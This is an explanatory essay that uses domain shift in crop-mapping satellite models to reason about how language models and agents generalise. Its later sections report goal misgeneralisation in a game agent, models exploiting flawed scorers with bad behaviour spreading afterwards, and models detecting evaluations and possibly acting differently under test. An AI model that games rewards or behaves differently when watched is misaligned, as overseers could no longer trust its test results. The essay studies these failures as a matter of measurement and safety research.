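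Label errors can also affect the repair, and overall accuracy may not reveal the effect. Long and colleagues' random forest scored slightly higher when trained on the unfiltered American crop map than on the cleaned labels, but the map it produced was speckled with isolated errors. Their best neural network, a transformer, did better with the clean labels.

### A better model, or one more region

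Suppose a model trained in the United States gets 43% of Romanian fields right, and after retraining on Romanian labels it gets 70% right on a fresh random sample. One explanation is that the embedding was good and only the last layer, which maps the embedding to a crop, was wrong. The old layer may have relied on the shape of fields, for example, while the new one relies on when they turn green. In that case, the retrained model should do better in other countries too. The other explanation is that the model has only learned what Romanian fields look like, and will do as badly in the next country as it did in Romania before retraining.

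The Romanian score is consistent with both explanations, so it can't distinguish between them. Neither can a small number of labels or a successful last-layer repair. Embeddings can reveal location, so even a simple last layer can learn rules that hold only in Romania.

To test whether the repair helps outside Romania, the user needs a third region, used for neither training nor repair. The user runs the original and repaired models on the same random sample of fields in, for example, Poland. An increase in accuracy from 45% to 65% would show that the repair helps beyond Romania, while no change would show that it was local.

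Each country may need its own last layer, though, so a local repair doesn't prove that the embedding is bad. To check, the user can train a new last layer on some of the Polish labels, on top of the original encoder, and test it on the rest. If that works with a few hundred labels, the embedding is sound, and the user can expect to need about as many in similar countries. A single third region may also resemble the second by luck, so a developer who plans to use the model widely should try several, including some whose farming and climate are very different from Romania's.

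Existing experiments come close to this test by adding regions to the original training data, which improved results in some new places but not in others. When Long and colleagues replaced some of the labels from one American area with labels from another, accuracy in Serbia improved for maize and soybeans but not for the "other" class. In RainShift, increasing the number of training regions from one to twelve reduced the GAN's error in Melanesia from 0.326 to 0.272, while the diffusion model's error in the Horn of Africa rose slightly, from 0.054 to 0.056.

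Someone who only wants a map of Romania can ignore the difference for one season, but it will matter there too if the next season brings different weather and crop varieties. In one of Long and colleagues' American areas, 2022 had a cool, wet spring and a late drought, and models trained on 2023 data did worse on that year. Adding data from 2021 improved accuracy on all three classes. A user who repairs a model with one year of labels should therefore keep part of the budget for a new random sample the following year.

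## What these results imply for other AI systems

People use language models, and agents built on them, for far more varied work than mapping crops. (An agent is a system that takes a series of actions, such as moves in a game or commands on a computer, instead of giving a single answer.) The case for treating satellite models as a guide to these systems rests on four premises:

1. A score on held-out data from the training source does not limit how much accuracy a model loses elsewhere.
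2. A model can learn a shortcut that fits all its training data and departs from the intended rule only in new conditions.
3. Confidence depends on how well an input matches the patterns a model has learned, and it can be high for inputs unlike anything in the training data.
4. Language models and agents will meet conditions that differ from their training in ways that matter.

If all four hold, such a system can fail in use without any warning from its test scores or its confidence. Studying more crop maps would not show how often such systems fail this way.

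### What a held-out score can limit

The premise about held-out scores is a matter of arithmetic, so it applies to any model. Suppose a share q of the cases a system meets in use are of a kind that its test left out. If its accuracy is a on the familiar cases and u on the new ones, then

accuracy in use = (1 − q) × a + q × u

The test measures a, but u could be anything from 0 to 1. With a = 0.95 and q = 0.2, accuracy in use is between 0.76 and 0.96. For a crop model in a country that supplied no labels, q may be close to 1, and then the test puts almost no limit on accuracy in use. Developers of general-purpose models try to keep q small by training and testing on very broad data, and they may succeed for most requests. But they can't calculate q, because they don't know what people will ask.

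### An agent that ran past the coin

A shortcut leads to wrong predictions in a crop model, and can lead to skilful but unwanted actions in an agent. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) used reinforcement learning, a form of trial and error in which good results earn a numerical reward, to train an agent to play CoinRun. In this video game, the player starts at the left of a level, avoids enemies and obstacles, and earns 10 points for reaching a coin.

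In every training level, the coin was at the right-hand end. The researchers then moved it to random places. The agent still got past the enemies and obstacles, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level.

Langosco and colleagues call this goal misgeneralisation: an agent keeps its skills in new conditions, but its behaviour fits a different goal from the one its designers rewarded. In a failure of capability, by contrast, the agent gets stuck or dies. Their definition makes no claim about what happens inside the agent. It looks only at the path τ that the agent takes, and compares two explanations of it:

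p_agt(τ) = Σ p(τ | R) η(R), summed over possible goals R

p_dev(τ) = Σ p(τ | d) η(d), summed over fixed rules of movement d

Here p(τ | R) is the probability that an agent pursuing goal R would take the path τ, p(τ | d) is the probability that rule d would produce it, and η is the prior weight of each goal or rule. Goal misgeneralisation occurs when the reward is low but p_agt is larger than p_dev.

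The researchers could calculate both in a small grid of squares. A path that led straight to the target's old position was millions of times more probable as the pursuit of some goal than as a fixed rule. For a memorised route that broke down when the starting point changed, the fixed rule was more than ten times as probable. The calculation quickly becomes impossible in larger environments, so for CoinRun they relied on experiments. To check whether the agent was heading for the wall at the end of the level or just moving right, they made the wall permeable. The agent ran through it in all 114 trials.

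The reward was correct throughout training, but it never distinguished getting the coin from running right, because the two always happened together. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) proves a general version of this. If the best behaviour for two goals is the same in every training situation but very different in some other situation, training may produce a capable agent that pursues the wrong goal there. The proof shows only that such an agent exists, not how likely training is to produce it.

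A tester can also mistake this failure for partial success. In a later experiment, *CoinRun* (2023), the standard agent did not seek out the moved coin but still got it in 59.13% of levels, close to the baseline agent's 55.50%.

### How far the yield model resembles the agent

The maize models that Adjei tested may have learned to recognise countries and predict each one's average yield, instead of judging the maize itself as intended. Either approach can score reasonably well when the test fields come from the training countries. Testing on a country left out of training distinguishes the two, just as moving the coin distinguishes the agent's two possible goals.

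More varied training data can help in both cases, though the game results are more encouraging. Putting the coin in a random place in just 2% of training levels greatly improved the agent's behaviour. In a replication, *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), scattering the coins over the last fifth of the level was enough for the agent to find them anywhere. But the designers knew exactly what to vary. Adding a sixth country to a maize model's training data changes soil, seed, weather and record-keeping all at once, and the developer can't be sure that these changes cover whatever will differ in a seventh.

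The yield model and the agent differ in what happens after they fail. In a new country, the yield model gives a wrong number, and any harm depends on what people do with it. The agent is still good at getting through levels, but it uses that skill to pursue the wrong goal. Langosco and colleagues argue that this could be more dangerous than incompetence, because a capable agent can bring about far worse situations than one that gets stuck. Satellite results can't confirm or refute that argument, though they do establish one step in it by showing that shortcuts can pass ordinary tests. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) describes goal misgeneralisation as similar to shortcut learning, but involving shortcut reward functions instead of shortcut policies.

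### Predicting which goal an agent will learn

In another of the 2021 experiments, an agent learned to reach a yellow diagonal line in a maze and then had to choose between a yellow gem and a red line. It chose the gem 89% of the time, so colour mattered more than shape. In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) found that shape usually mattered more than colour in their own mazes. The networks and objects differed between the studies, but a designer can't rely on a rule of thumb about which feature an agent will follow.

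The choices in the newer study were orderly, though. Brown and Young trained agents to reach one coloured shape, or first one and then another, and tested them on 276 pairs of objects. They gave each object a score s for each agent and modelled the choices as

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(s_A − s_B)))

This formula, with scores fitted to three-quarters of the pairs, correctly predicted the more frequent choice in 89.73% of the remaining pairs. Features that had earned a reward in the first stage of training stayed attractive to the agents after the second, even when they no longer earned anything. A simple model of the training history also predicted the agents' preferences well, including for kinds of training sequence it had not been fitted to. The evidence so far comes from small agents in mazes, but if this held for language models, which are also trained in several stages, developers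 could anticipate some failures before deployment.

The minimax regret paper proposes to prevent the problem by training the agent on the levels where it has the most regret, the gap between the best achievable reward and the agent's own. An agent that always runs right has high regret on levels where the coin is somewhere else, so training concentrates on those levels. This helps only if the program that generates levels can move the coin.

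*Shallow Beliefs* (2026) studied a related problem in language models. Some models learned in training to exploit flaws in how a program scored their work, and afterwards behaved worse in unrelated tests. Removing the flaws reduced this spread of bad behaviour, as did inoculation prompting, in which the training instructions present the exploit as acceptable. The researchers also trained the models on synthetic documents meant to instil a belief that would stop the spread. The models seemed to hold the belief when tested for it directly, but the bad behaviour spread anyway. A check that a model passes before further training may therefore be a poor guide to its behaviour afterwards.

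### General-purpose models by country and region

There is also direct evidence that general-purpose models do worse on some regions than others. For *RegioZH* (Zheng, Wu and colleagues, 2026), native speakers from five places wrote multiple-choice questions about local Chinese expressions. A question can have several right options, and a model has to pick all of them and no others. The table gives accuracy in percent for five of the 11 models.

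| | Mainland China | Taiwan | Malaysia | Hong Kong | Singapore |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 78.8 | 81.9 | 73.6 | 80.8 | 42.7 |
| GPT-5.1 | 81.0 | 77.6 | 71.9 | 61.5 | 57.7 |
| Qwen3-30B | 69.2 | 75.6 | 60.8 | 66.2 | 36.5 |
| GLM-4-32B | 66.0 | 71.8 | 68.3 | 39.8 | 39.8 |
| SEA-LION-v4-27B | 67.7 | 74.2 | 61.5 | 8.5 | 36.9 |
| Average of 11 models | 58.1 | 60.9 | 54.2 | 39.4 | 31.5 |
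| People | 85.6 | 83.4 | 78.1 | 81.5 | 79.5 |

The human scores help separate the models' weakness from the difficulty of the questions. Between the Mainland China and Singapore questions, human accuracy fell by 6 points, GPT-5.1's by 23 and DeepSeek's by 36. SEA-LION, built for Southeast Asia, did about twice as well on Taiwan as on Singapore, so a model's stated regional focus cannot replace testing. DeepSeek did slightly better on Hong Kong than on Mainland China, so the loss is not universal.

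Users of a language model, unlike users of a crop model, can try to improve its answers by rewording the prompt. When Zheng and colleagues told five of the models to answer as an expert, accuracy rose in 20 of 25 combinations of model and region. The average gain for Singapore was only 3.8 points, a small part of the gap.

*EuraGovExam* (Kim, Gil and colleagues, 2026) found larger gaps when it tested 28 vision-language models, which take both images and text, on scanned questions from civil service exams. Some models got more than 90% of the Taiwanese questions right but less than 30% of the Japanese ones, and the widest gap between two regions for a single model was 67.9 points. Across all the models, accuracy varied 2.52 times as much by region as by subject. Japanese exam papers mix scripts and sometimes print text vertically, and the test counted any missing or badly formatted answer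 as wrong, so the low Japanese scores do not show that the models know little about Japan.

Many of the gaps follow wealth. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites a study in which models answered 79% of questions about everyday American culture correctly and 12% of those about Ethiopian culture. In one format of *BLEnD-Vis* (2025), a test of cultural knowledge, average accuracy was 66% for the United Kingdom and 44% for Ethiopia. *AI Sees Your Location, But With A Bias Toward The Wealthy World* (2025) asked four models to name the city in a street photograph. They were right for 56.5% of images from Western countries and 37.4% of those from Africa. The gap was 26.8 points for GPT-4o but only 9.7 for Gemini-1.5-Pro, so it depends heavily on the model. (Both are old models by now.)

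According to *GeoBiaset* (2026), earlier work also found that models tend to mistake photographs from Africa for ones from richer countries. Similarly, a classifier's output can drift towards the most common answers in its training data when an input is unfamiliar. *Where Do Images Come From?* (2026) found that training data are uneven, with large differences between regions in the captions of three widely used image collections.

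Wealth is a weak predictor for any single country, however. In *Large language models accurately predict public perceptions of support for climate action* (2026), Gemini's errors tended to be smaller in richer countries, but the correlation of −0.52 leaves nearly three-quarters of the variation unexplained. There are also exceptions, such as Velvet-14B in *When Trivia Is Not Trivial* (2026), which answered 66% of questions about Africa correctly and 59% of those about Europe. The African questions may have been easier. Most of these comparisons can't rule out such differences in difficulty because they include no human scores for each region.

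Adjei held a region out of training, but none of these studies did. The models' training data presumably included some text or images from every country in the tests. The results therefore show the effect of thin coverage, and a language model's accuracy in conditions absent from its training data could be better or worse.

### Confidence when the answer is wrong

The CoinRun agent had an internal signal somewhat like confidence. Part of its network, the critic, estimated how much reward was still to come. This estimate was much higher at the end of a level than elsewhere, and the presence of a coin there made no discernible difference.

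Zheng and colleagues measured the calibration of GLM-4-32B by calculating the probability it gave to every possible combination of options. Its expected calibration error (ECE) was 0.66 for Singapore and at most 0.21 for Hong Kong, although its accuracy in the main test was 39.8% for both. A model that is right 39.8% of the time and overconfident throughout can't have an ECE above 0.602, so GLM was probably less accurate on Singapore in the calibration test, which used a different scoring method. Even so, it was far more overconfident about Singapore than about Hong Kong.

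A distance check would have flagged the wrong region. The researchers compared the model's embeddings using a measure that is close to zero when two sets of texts have the same distribution. Informal text from Hong Kong was about 1.2 away from the other regions' text in simplified characters, while Singapore's was less than 0.15 away. Some of the Singaporean questions look ordinary because they use common words with local meanings. In Singapore and Malaysia, for example, the Chinese phrase for playing football can also mean Milo, a chocolate malt drink. This is concept shift, which no check of the inputs alone can detect.

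Overconfidence also appears in what models write about their own answers. In *KoSimpleQA* (2025), a test of facts about Korea, models often stated a confidence near 100% for wrong answers. ECE was 0.615 for HCX SEED-14B, a model specialised in Korean, and 0.714 for the much larger Llama 3.1-70B. In *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages* (2025), 11% of GPT-4o's confidently worded answers were wrong in English and 18% in Mandarin.

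Some failures are visible, though. *Global AI Bias Audit for Technical Governance* (2026) found a close relationship between a country's level of development and how often Llama-3 declined to answer or reported having no data. The audit did not check whether the figures Llama-3 did supply were correct, so it can't show how many errors came without warning.

### Where the comparison with geography fails

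Researchers can test a geospatial model on a country left out of its training data, but nobody can list all the conditions a general-purpose model will meet, because they include requests, tools and combinations of tasks that don't exist yet. Developers therefore combine several partial methods. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) describes fixed evaluations, monitoring during training and deployment, simulated deployment, and auditing in which testers try to provoke bad behaviour. Simulations can only include conditions that their designers have thought of or recorded.

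It is also harder to say what counts as new. Romania is either in a crop model's labelled data or it isn't, but a language model may have seen a topic twice or two million times. *Predictable Confabulations* (2026) tested how well models recall scholarly references and found that the quality of recall roughly follows an S-shaped function σ of model size and topic frequency:

recall ≈ σ(α log N + β log f + γ)

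Here N is the number of parameters, f measures how much of the training data concerns the topic, and α, β and γ are fitted constants. The formula explained about 60% of the variation among 16 models. If α and β were equal, a topic ten times as rare would need a model ten times as large. At the low end, models fabricate references that follow a template. The gradual decline is useful in one way, because developers can test rare topics to get some idea of how performance will fall on rarer ones. Developers of a crop model have no comparable scale for estimating how its performance will change between Nebraska and Romania.

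Testing an AI system can change the result. Kolluru and colleagues tested the Prithvi crop model on the same kind of images that users would give it. Safety tests for language models, however, often look different from real requests, and the models can detect the difference. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) found that a simple classifier could use a model's internal activations to distinguish test prompts from real ones, with an AUC above 0.7 for all six models studied. It also reports that an outside evaluator declined to assess one frontier model's alignment because the model so often mentioned that it was being tested.

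As with the detectors that separate Western from Eastern Europe, this doesn't show that the models act on the difference. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026) found in 37 open models that detecting a test and behaving differently in it can diverge substantially. *Evaluation Awareness Beyond English* (2026) cites an earlier study in which only five of 25 models had a gap of more than 1% in how often they complied with requests. Measurements of test awareness are also fragile. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) showed that changing which model wrote the "real" conversations can reorder the ranking of the models under test. Test awareness is therefore a reason to doubt a good safety score, but its effect has to be measured for each model.

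Finally, a surveyor can visit a field and see what grows there, but experts may disagree about whether open-ended work, such as a research plan or a long programming task, is good, and checking it can take longer than producing it. An AI system's intentions are even harder to check. Cotra (2026) writes in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that there are no settled methods for measuring whether AI systems might try to undermine human control, and that training may just have taught models to do well on the published tests. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) examined one company's account of such risks for the evaluation group METR, but they relied solely on the company's internal report and call their review relatively lightweight.

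A developer can still draw a random sample of real tasks and have people check the results, much as a ministry samples fields. But the most worrying failures may be very rare. If a system fails independently on a share p of tasks, the chance of seeing no failures in n tasks is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives an upper limit on p of about 3/n. After 400 tasks without a failure, the true rate could still be as high as 0.75%, or 7,500 failures in a million tasks. That would be an excellent result for a crop map. For an agent that could do serious damage in a single task, the developer might want a limit of one in a million. That would take about three million checked tasks without a failure, all drawn from the conditions in which people will use the agent.
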